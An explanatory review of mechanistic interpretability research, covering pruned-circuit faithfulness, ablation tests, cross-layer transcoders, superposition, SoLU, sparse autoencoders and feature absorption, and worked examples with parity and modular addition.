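
Suppose many nodes in the full model each push the final activations slightly towards the right answer. Their pushes add up to 2 and the activations have an overall size of 10, so the push is 0.2 after rescaling. A circuit keeps a single node with a push of 0.5, and the overall size falls to 1, so the push is still 0.5 after rescaling. The circuit has lost three quarters of the original signal but favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

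To close the loophole, Drori ran the full model on each batch of text, saved the numbers that LayerNorm divided by, and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the remaining push would then be only 0.05. With these numbers fixed, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

However, freezing the scales did not reliably make circuits behave like the full model. On the two-name task with the scales frozen, circuits from the 3,072-channel model did better on same-gender prompts, while those from the 1,024-channel model did worse. Drori found this surprising and suggests that luck may have played a part. The pruning settings came from one search per model and task, and all 100 runs shared them, so an unlucky choice would have affected every run.

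### Is the pruning method or the sparse training at fault?

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. The sparse models may contain faithful circuits that a better search would find, and those circuits may also be smaller than the ones in dense models. Drori recommends repeating the comparison with an improved method to check. Until then, the evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits depends on a pruning method that can find the wrong mechanism.

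The replication also differed from the original in how it treated excluded nodes, which may have made its circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues froze these nodes at their average activations, whereas Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. A commenter reported generally finding the opposite. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Some of the failures might therefore be rarer in Gao and colleagues' own circuits.

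Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly, by ranking the model's nodes by how much damage removing each one did and calculating what share of the top 20 appeared in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on most text and seemed to have no particular meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes mainly keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant would, and so does not treat the low scores as strong evidence against the circuits.

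### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They say full confidence in a circuit would require some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It makes two demands:

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other should not affect performance.
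2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on other text should not affect performance.

Gao and colleagues' circuits meet the first requirement on some tasks but not others. The binarisation test described earlier is closely related to this requirement, because if a node depends on graded values, its activations are not interchangeable. In their early experiments, the second requirement was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation criterion.

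Mean ablation can miss the effect of a node outside the circuit. Suppose a unit switches on when its total input exceeds 0.5. The circuit supplies 0.8, and an outside node supplies 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Mean ablation replaces the outside node's value with its average, 0, which the node never takes, so the total is 0.8 and the unit is always on. With the node's real values, the total is either 1.8 or −0.2, and the unit is off half the time.

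Gao and colleagues argue that the loss of rigour is "not so bad". Replacing activations with their averages can distort the results only if the circuit depends on nodes that are supposed to be irrelevant. Even then, they argue, unrealistic activations should hurt performance much more often than help it, so mean ablation should make a model look less interpretable than it is. Performance also collapsed when they removed a circuit from the full model, which makes it less likely that the circuit left out something essential.

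This argument would be stronger if the researchers had chosen the excluded nodes without looking at performance. Pruning searches a vast number of combinations for one in which the removals help, so it may find one even if removals hurt on average. Drori's nonsense task shows that such combinations exist, at least when the excluded nodes are set to zero. Checking whether the full model needs the circuit for the task would probably expose the nonsense circuit, because the full model can't do that task anyway. The check would be less useful for detecting a node that the model needs for one purpose and the circuit uses for another.

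Mean ablation does have an advantage over activation patching, a common test that swaps activations between two similar prompts. When the task is to track a variable's type, both prompts use the same variable name, so swapping activations cannot reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation also removes information about the name, so a circuit must include that part to pass. Gao and colleagues got good scores more easily with patching, but found the circuits less satisfactory.

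### Removing the most damaging combination

A commenter on Drori's post proposed removing a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit, or searching for the subset whose removal does the most damage, instead of removing them all at once. If these nodes are irrelevant, it should not matter which of them are present. In the earlier example with two cancelling nodes, the one-node circuit works when the other node is removed but fails when the test leaves it in. The commenter says this test also removes the need to freeze LayerNorm.

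*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each of a network's weight matrices into simple pieces that read from one direction in activation space and write to another, then checks the pieces by removing them at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for the most damaging removals and applied the method to a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them on each token.

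Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces that make the model predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows how this probability changed when they kept different sets of pieces.

| How they chose the set | Pieces kept | Rest removed together | Rest removed at random | Most damaging removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the rest together | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
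| Using random and damaging removals | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" by favouring a pronoun. The same six also work for "The lady lost her crown". But they are more confident than the full model, which is a warning sign, and removing certain other pieces destroys the prediction. A set of 14 pieces that the researchers chose using random removals failed in the same way, so random testing alone was not enough.

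The short explanation was incomplete but not made up, since its two pathways were also the strongest in the 150-piece version. It left out the pieces that stop the model from predicting other words. The 150-piece version is also incomplete, since its probability still fell to 0.443 in the hardest test, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of it.

Another example shows how ordinary ablation can give the wrong answer about a whole layer. The model has to close an angle bracket after "<u, v". Removing certain attention pieces in layer 1 from the full model cuts the probability of the right bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so those pieces matter. But when they are removed from the pruned version, along with all the other excluded pieces, the probability stays at about 1, and an analyst would conclude that they were irrelevant. Under the most damaging removals, the probability falls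 to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

Passing the harder test also matters for combining explanations. In principle, someone could invent a separate piece for every sentence in a data set, each giving the right output for that sentence alone. Each piece would work perfectly with the others removed, but together they would be a lookup table that wouldn't explain how the network computes. Leaving the other pieces in place reveals this because they interfere with one another.

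It is still unclear how hard the test should be. A strong enough search can exploit tiny random effects in parts that hardly matter, and reject an explanation that is good enough for most purposes. The commenter therefore recommended using one set of removals for a whole batch of text, so that the search can't tailor them to each input. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of the whole model withstood 20 steps of searching fairly well, but broke down completely by 160. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the changes people would realistically make to the model.

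The forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says these findings cast doubt on most existing methods for finding subnetworks. Gao and colleagues used a method of this kind to find their circuits. But Bushnaq and colleagues studied a dense model and used pieces of weight matrices instead of nodes, so their results do not show how much larger the circuits of a sparse model would have to be.

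### Simplified models that generalise differently

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), which Gao and colleagues cite as a warning, had already found a similar problem with other ways of simplifying a model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets and completing code. They simplified the models' internal representations with methods such as singular value decomposition, which can reduce a set of activations to the few directions in which they vary most. They then compared each simplified model with the original on data like the training data and on systematically different inputs.

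The simplified models matched the originals more closely on the familiar data than on new kinds of input. On the new inputs, some originals succeeded where their simplified versions failed, as in Drori's experiment with names. In other cases the simplified version generalised better than the original. This mismatch is harder to notice, because a researcher who studied the simplified model would credit the original with a more general rule than it had learned.

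### Transcoders that skip a step

Simplification can also hide the order in which a model computes things. Researchers can train a transcoder for each layer to predict the layer's output from its input, then trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. But the same feature often reappears in several layers, which makes the circuits long. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this repetition by letting one feature contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. According to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Ameisen and colleagues showed that this gives sparser and more interpretable circuits than a separate transcoder for each layer.

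*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that the extra sparsity can come from leaving out real steps. The researchers built a network by hand to compute a logical formula with four inputs:

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it had no active features in the second layer. Four features in the first layer each detected one of the four input combinations that make the formula true, and wrote the final answer directly. Four others detected when one of the XORs was false.

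The resulting circuit shows the answer coming straight from the inputs, as if from a lookup table. In the real network, the answer depends on the second layer, and disabling that layer's only unit makes the answer impossible to compute. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered this two-step structure.

The training penalty helps to explain the shortcut. Once a feature is active, having it write to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there. In one common version, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would add up to 4. The sparsity penalty therefore favours an explanation with fewer steps, whether or not the network skips those steps.

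The researchers found signs of the same bias in real language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the predicted word came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, whereas with separate transcoders the influence was spread fairly evenly across layers.

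The two methods also gave conflicting accounts of how Gemma completes a passage from the MIT software licence, where the next word is "sell". Separate transcoders suggested that the model used general features for lists of present-tense verbs, together with features specific to the licence. The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had simply memorised the passage. To test the first account, the researchers wrote 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs. The general features were active at the expected places in 11 of these prompts and in none of 20 control prompts. Changing the strength of these features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

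This supports the view that the cross-layer transcoder missed a real intermediate step, but it is weaker evidence than the hand-built network because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The researchers propose interrupting the signal between two layers as a more direct check. The behaviour should survive if both layers merely strengthen the same feature, and break if the later layer transforms what the earlier one computed.

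## Does sparse activity give each unit a single meaning?

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders both rely on sparse activity to produce features that a person can name. If a hundred units respond to every input, the network can spread each concept over all of them, and no single unit has to mean anything. Limiting the response to three units means those three must represent the whole input, so each should stand for something definite.

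Sparse activity limits how many units respond at once, but each unit can still respond to several different things. Suppose one unit responds to both cats and cars. If cats and cars rarely appear together, the network has no more active units per image than it would with a separate unit for each, and it needs one fewer unit. Whether networks share units like this depends on how many concepts they have to store, how many units they have, and how often the concepts occur together.

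### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* examined this trade-off in networks small enough to draw. Each input x is a list of features, which are numbers standing for properties such as "contains a dog's snout". A feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers, h, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

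x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by feature importance. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network stores only the two most important features, at right angles, if all five are always on. If the features are rarely on, it stores all five. When they are equally important and each is on 5 percent of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon.

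The pentagon works because the network can usually recover which feature is on. Feature 1 is at 0 degrees and the others are at 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. To read a feature back, the network measures how far h extends in that feature's direction. The table gives these readings before the bias and the ReLU, with every direction of length 1.

| Features that are on | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
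|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is on, the ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative bias removes the two false readings of 0.31. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is off. If each feature is on 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together for only about 2 percent of inputs. The network therefore gains more from storing extra features than it loses when features interfere with each other. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on together for 81 percent of inputs.

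A network can therefore pack more features into the same units when those features are sparser in the data. Neither hidden unit in the pentagon has a single meaning. The unit for the horizontal axis is nonzero for all five features. Real text probably encourages this packing, because any given sentence leaves out most of the people, places and ideas that a language model has to represent.

This argument assumes that the data are sparse, not that the hidden units are. Forcing the hidden units to be sparse too would discourage the pentagon arrangement, because four of its five directions use both units. Even then, two units could not give each of five features its own unit, so the network would have to drop some features or let unrelated ones share a unit. Sparse activity can therefore separate the features only if there are enough units for each to have its own.

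In a toy model with two features and one hidden dimension, the network switched abruptly between ignoring the less important feature, storing both in the same dimension, and giving one feature the dimension to itself. This may be why some units in real networks are easy to label while others are not, although the researchers say it is very unclear how much of their toy model applies to real networks.

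### Softmax Linear Units

A few months earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to discourage sharing by changing how units in a language model compete. They replaced the usual activation function in the multilayer perceptrons with this one:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives larger numbers much larger shares. SoLU multiplies each unit's total by its share, so strong units suppress weak ones.

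| Totals going into four units | Activations coming out |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |

A feature concentrated in one unit passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four units loses three quarters of its strength. Training should therefore favour features that align with single units.

SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. The superposition hypothesis predicts this loss, because a network can store fewer features if they cannot share units. With a LayerNorm step added after SoLU, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

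Some of the researchers rated 60 units from each model without knowing which model each unit came from. They spent a minute or two per unit, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35 to about 60 percent. One unit, for instance, responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

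In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With 60 units per model, this difference of about five units could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions, so SoLU did not cause the whole improvement.

Elhage and colleagues also worried that the LayerNorm could keep some features hidden. Because LayerNorm centres activations on zero before rescaling them, it can undo SoLU's suppression. For example, SoLU shrinks the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), but LayerNorm restores it to (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature spread over several units can then reach the next layer at full strength, even though its activations before the LayerNorm, which the raters saw, are small. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to read and others harder.

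The researchers later became more pessimistic about the ratings too. Raters saw only the passages that activated each unit most strongly, which can hide the unit's other meanings. SoLU makes this problem worse because it pushes mixed signals towards small values. The experiment is good evidence that competition between units gives more of them one main meaning, but it doesn't show that those units have no other meanings.

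### Adding sparsity after training

A sparse autoencoder avoids the shortage of units by adding more of them outside the model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, left the language model unchanged and trained a second network to rewrite its activations:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ

Here x is a list of the model's activations. Each row of M is a direction in the dictionary, and each entry of c is the strength of one feature. The first part of the loss measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x, and the second is an L1 penalty on the strengths. A larger α gives sparser features but a less accurate reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every row at 1 so that the network could not lower the penalty by rescaling.

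The pentagon shows why this can undo superposition. A dictionary with five entries can describe each feature with one active entry, for a penalty of 1. Describing the feature at 72 degrees with the two original axes takes strengths of 0.31 and 0.95, for a penalty of 1.26. The penalty is therefore lower when the dictionary's entries point in the same directions as the features.

Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each dictionary feature from examples and then predict the feature's activations on other text. They scored each feature by the correlation between its predicted and real activations. On average, dictionary features scored higher than the units of the model being studied, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Scores also varied widely between features, from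 −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one layer.

One of the clearest features activated only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. But it did not activate on every apostrophe, because other features activated on the apostrophes in words such as "we'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophes" therefore does not specify which apostrophes activate the feature.

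### Feature absorption

The gaps in the apostrophe example follow a pattern. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found gaps that look arbitrary and traced them to the sparsity penalty.

Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for the word "short". Both should be active every time "short" appears. The autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and switching the general feature off for that word.

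| Word | With separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | "starts with S" is on, cost 1 | "starts with S" is on, cost 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" are on, cost 2 | only "short" is on, cost 1 |

Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty rewards this. Let p be the probability that the specific feature is present, q the probability that only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, and the expected penalty is:

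p(2 − δ) + q

This falls steadily as δ rises, from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption when p = 0.05 and q = 0.20. In an autoencoder that fixes every direction's length at 1, the combined feature has to fire at about 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the total of 2 from two features firing at 1 each.

They saw the same thing in a simulation with four features at right angles to each other and an autoencoder with exactly four units, so there was no superposition to undo and no shortage of units. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the specific feature absorbed the general one. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time.

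The "short" example comes from a real autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature and ablated only the rest, there was no significant effect.

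Researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in sparser and wider dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, states more generally that the sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one concept implies another. First letters are one convenient example, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts.

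A unit with a single meaning should be on only when its concept is present, and whenever it is present. Chanin and colleagues found that very sparse dictionaries tend to meet the first requirement and fail the second, while less sparse ones do the reverse. When the concept was a token's first letter, the best balance was at roughly 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Anyone who uses a feature to monitor for something, such as deceptive behaviour, depends on the second requirement, which extra sparsity makes harder to meet.

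### Do sparser dictionaries mix fewer concepts?

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary units with dictionary features on text sorted into classes, such as parts of speech or news topics. For each class, they found the 80 units or features with the highest average activation. When the classes were nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, all four shared about 38 percent of the ordinary model's top units and about 18 percent of the top features in a dictionary of about 16,000. Larger dictionaries had less overlap on all five data sets, but none eliminated it.

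A unit can be active for two classes and still distinguish them by how strongly it activates, so they also compared the full range of activations. For k classes, a unit's separability is:

√(JSD / log₂ k), where JSD = H(all classes combined) − average H(each class)

H is the entropy of the unit's activations. The score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The table shows the average over all units for Gemma 2 2B.

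| Units | Active per token | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | nearly all | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 16,000 features | 285 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 features | 116 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 65,000 features | 197 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 65,000 features | 93 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

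At each dictionary size, the sparser version separated the classes better. The scoring rule may explain part of this improvement, because it gives a 1 to any unit that is active for only one class. A feature that fires only once in the data set therefore scores 1 whatever it means, and sparser dictionaries are likely to contain more rare features. The classes are also broad. A feature for both tennis and horse racing would score 1 if sports news were the only class covering them, while a feature for capital letters would score badly despite having one clear meaning.

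The benefit may also disappear at higher sparsity. In an August 2025 preprint with the same title, Fereidouni and colleagues tested dictionaries with as few as 15 active features. On one set of film reviews, separability dropped by 18 percent as active features fell from 116 to 55. On another, it dropped by 11.5 percent as they fell from 48 to 15. The published version replaces these two data sets with others and compares only dictionaries with at least 93 active features, so its results do not contradict the preprint's.

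A more direct test is to remove one concept and check whether the others are affected. If each feature had a single meaning, switching off the features for nouns should not affect accuracy on verbs. When Fereidouni and colleagues switched off the features most active for one part of speech, in the sparser 65,000-feature dictionary, accuracy fell by 68 percentage points both for that class and for the others. A gentler method, which weakened a feature mainly when its activation was at a strength typical of the target class, lowered accuracy by 58 points for the target and 28 for the others.

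Much of the distinction between classes therefore lay in how strongly features were active, and binary features would discard that information. However, the test excluded features that were active on less than a tenth of a class's examples. These are probably the most specific features, so the result applies mainly to common ones.

### When only 50 units may respond

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, pushed activation sparsity much further and concluded that interpretability collapses. They used two sets of computer-generated images. dSprites shows white shapes that vary in five ways, such as size and position, and Shapes3D shows coloured objects in a room that vary in six ways. A network learned to compress each image into ten numbers and rebuild it. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units re-encoded the activations of one of the network's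 layers.

They lowered the limit on active units per image from 500 to 50 over 50 passes through the data. They called a unit dead if it was active on fewer than 0.1 percent of images, and specialised if its mutual information with one of the factors was above 0.5. Mutual information is how much an observer learns about the factor, on average, from seeing the unit's activation. In separate runs, they replaced the limit with an L1 penalty that grew a hundredfold during training.

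| Images and method | Dead units | Specialised units | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, 50 active | 34% | 1,188 or 328 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| dSprites, L1 penalty | 42% | 479 | 0.23 ± 0.25 |
| Shapes3D, 50 active | 63% | 328 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |
| Shapes3D, L1 penalty | 91% | 86 | 0.17 ± 0.07 |

With 500 active units, only 1.2 percent of units were dead on dSprites and 4.8 percent on Shapes3D. At the limit of 50 active units, a further 100 passes barely changed the share of dead units. Raising the threshold for counting a unit as dead from 0.05 to 1 percent of images had a larger effect, increasing the share from 34 to 48 percent on dSprites and from 59 to 69 percent on Shapes3D, though many units were dead at every threshold.

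The evidence that specialised units disappear is less consistent. Roy and colleagues give two conflicting counts for dSprites at 50 active units. One is 328, which would mean that most of the original 1,188 specialised units were lost. The other is about 1,188, the starting count for extended training from the same point, which would mean that none had been lost by then. Extended training then cut the number by 54 percent on dSprites but raised it by 82 percent on Shapes3D, so sparsity did not have a uniform effect.

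The definition of "specialised" also makes it harder for sparse units to qualify. If we count only whether a unit is on or off, it must be on for about 11 percent of images to carry half a bit of information. With 50 active units per image, at most about 450 of the 8,192 units can be on that often, compared with about 4,500 when 500 may be active. These limits are not strict if the threshold is in bits, because differences in activation strength can add information. But a unit that responds only to small hearts in the top left corner has an obvious meaning and would still fail the test, because it is off for nearly every image.

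The limit does not force units to die in the same way. If all 8,192 units shared the activity equally, each would be active on 0.6 percent of images, six times the threshold below which a unit counts as dead. But the training method makes equal sharing unlikely, because a unit outside the top 50 for an image receives no correction from that image. A unit that rarely reaches the top 50 therefore has few chances to become more active. An L1 penalty does not withhold corrections in this way, but it directly rewards inactivity. Roy and colleagues tried to revive inactive units, and they acknowledge that an improved revival method produced different death rates from those they first reported.

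Dead units also shouldn't count as unreadable, because they have nothing to explain and a person can ignore them. The network still rebuilt the images about as accurately as before, so the remaining units were enough for the task, and images that vary in only five or six ways may not need 8,192 features. A large number of dead units shows that much of the dictionary is wasted, but it is weak evidence about whether each remaining unit has a single meaning.

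Roy and colleagues call it a paradox that the disentanglement score stayed stable while units died. This score, the mutual information gap, is high when each factor is represented mainly by a single number. They measured it on the network's ten compressed numbers, not on the 8,192 dictionary units, so the two results describe different parts of the system. The score also varied so much between the three runs that a substantial change could have gone undetected; in one case, the spread was larger than the average.

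### Ordinary units in small circuits

If ordinary units mix many concepts, circuits made from them should need far more parts than circuits made from dictionary features. Arora and colleagues compared the two and found that much of the apparent gap in size depended on where researchers had measured the units.

In a multilayer perceptron, each hidden unit applies its activation function, and a weight matrix then mixes the units' activations into the layer's output. Earlier comparisons used the numbers in that output as the "neurons". Mixing spreads each hidden unit's activity over many of those numbers, just as rotating the axes makes a sparse pattern look dense. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing instead, circuits were about 100 times smaller.

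They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their averages. The score for a circuit was:

(preference with the circuit − preference with every unit replaced) / (preference of the full model − preference with every unit replaced)

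A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. They also replaced only the circuit, which should reduce the score to 0. With the standard estimate of influence, circuits of ordinary units still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features. A better method closed the gap, and about 200 units then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Using ordinary units also avoids the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which always leaves part of the model's activity unexplained.

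Some of the units had recognisable roles. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method selected 257 units. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single unit switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

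This weakens one argument for sparse dictionaries, since small circuits did not require an extra sparsity penalty. It does not show that the ordinary units have single meanings. A unit that responds to both Texas and an unrelated topic would look like a pure Texas unit in questions about state capitals, because the other topic never comes up. The 23 units were also a hand-picked minority, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many units for a person to interpret easily.

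## When does a simpler network need a longer explanation?

Pruning, sparse training and saturation each reduce the number of weights, active units or values a unit can take. The simplified network can still need a longer explanation, because the length also depends on the language used to write the explanation. One example is a network that computes the parity function, which is small enough to build by hand.

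### Parity on eight inputs

Parity is true when an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs it is XOR, which takes three on-or-off units. An OR unit is on when at least one input is on, an AND unit is on when both are, and an output unit is on when OR is on and AND is off. Each unit has two incoming weights. For eight inputs, a network can take the XOR of each of four pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one result is left. The seven XORs take 21 units and 42 weights. Fully connected layers of the same sizes would have 126 weights, so this network omits two thirds of the possible weights.

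This network is sparse, every unit is saturated, and no unit takes input from more than two others. But the shortest list of and-or rules over the inputs has 128 rules with eight conditions each. A rule that leaves out x₃ applies to pairs of input patterns that differ only in x₃. One pattern in each pair has an odd number of ones and the other an even number, so the rule is wrong about one of them. The same is true of leaving out any other input, so every rule must include all eight and covers only one pattern. The list needs 128 rules because 128 of the 256 patterns have an odd number of ones.

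The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs.

| Inputs | Units in the XOR tree | Weights | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 21 | 42 | 128 | 8 |
| 16 | 45 | 90 | 32,768 | 16 |
| 32 | 93 | 186 | about 2.1 billion | 32 |

The English phrase "the number of ones is odd" describes parity for every row. Parity looks complicated in the and-or language because that language has no operator for counting.

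If the language used for explanations can count, a denser network may even have the shorter explanation. Suppose a network has eight hidden units, each connected to all eight inputs, and unit k is on when at least k inputs are on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are. All 72 weights in this network are nonzero, but one sentence describes all eight hidden units. The sparse tree has 30 fewer weights but 12 more units, and its units play several different roles.

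In González's rule-extraction experiments, pruning removed only 63 percent of the weights from the network for eight-input parity, compared with 86 to 98 percent for the other nineteen functions. With all 256 parity patterns available, six of the 30 versions of the extraction method ran past the 24-hour limit while substituting one layer's rules into the next. The rules for the later layers were more than 98 percent accurate on average, but those linking the inputs to the first hidden layer were only 93 percent accurate. Their mistakes fell on different patterns and added up when the method combined the layers.

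The method's decision trees handle parity poorly because they choose one test at a time. Splitting the patterns by any single input leaves each half with as many odd patterns as even ones, so no first test looks useful. Only two versions of the method recovered the function acceptably, with 90 and 80 percent accuracy, and both started from pruned networks. Sparsity helped because each unit in the first hidden layer of those networks had only a few inputs, so a tree could describe it exactly.

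Neural networks learned the function much more easily than the extraction method could describe it. Networks trained on 90 percent of the patterns were right on 92 percent of the rest. González saw this as a considerable weakness of rule extraction, and elsewhere suggested using "at least M of N" rules, like Towell and Shavlik's, when ordinary rules become too complex.

### Addition on a circle

Dense weights can also have a short description. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the correct answer is 7. The model stored 128 values for each number and had 512 hidden units in its multilayer perceptron.

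The stored values show no obvious pattern when read one at a time. Nanda and colleagues broke them down into waves across the numbers from 0 to 112. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and the rest of the model made significant use of five of them. Like the steady musical note in the earlier example, the table of values is dense on its ordinary axes but sparse when expressed as frequencies.

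The waves place the numbers on circles. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of a × k × 360/113 degrees, and adding b means rotating by b's angle. The model works in four steps:

1. The table supplies the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b.
2. The attention heads and hidden units multiply these to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
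3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 when c is right.
4. The model adds up these scores over its five frequencies, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would not be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. At frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the answer eight places away scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer eight places away scores 1.4.

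Several tests support this account. Removing the five frequencies left the model performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A formula with one coefficient per frequency explained 95 percent of the variation in the model's 1.4 million output scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, almost exactly reproduce the table of 57,856 weights from the hidden units to the output. A full account still needs the strength of each hidden unit's contribution to each pattern, which takes 5,120 numbers.

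Early in training, the same model had just as many parameters but no such description. It had memorised the 30 percent of sums it was trained on and did badly on the rest, so the best explanation would have been close to a list of several thousand sums.

Pruning could make a network of this kind harder to describe. If someone set scattered entries of a wave to zero, the description would need a list of those entries as well as the wave's frequency. The short description also depends on knowing to look for waves, and nobody knows in advance what kind of description will suit a network trained on ordinary text.

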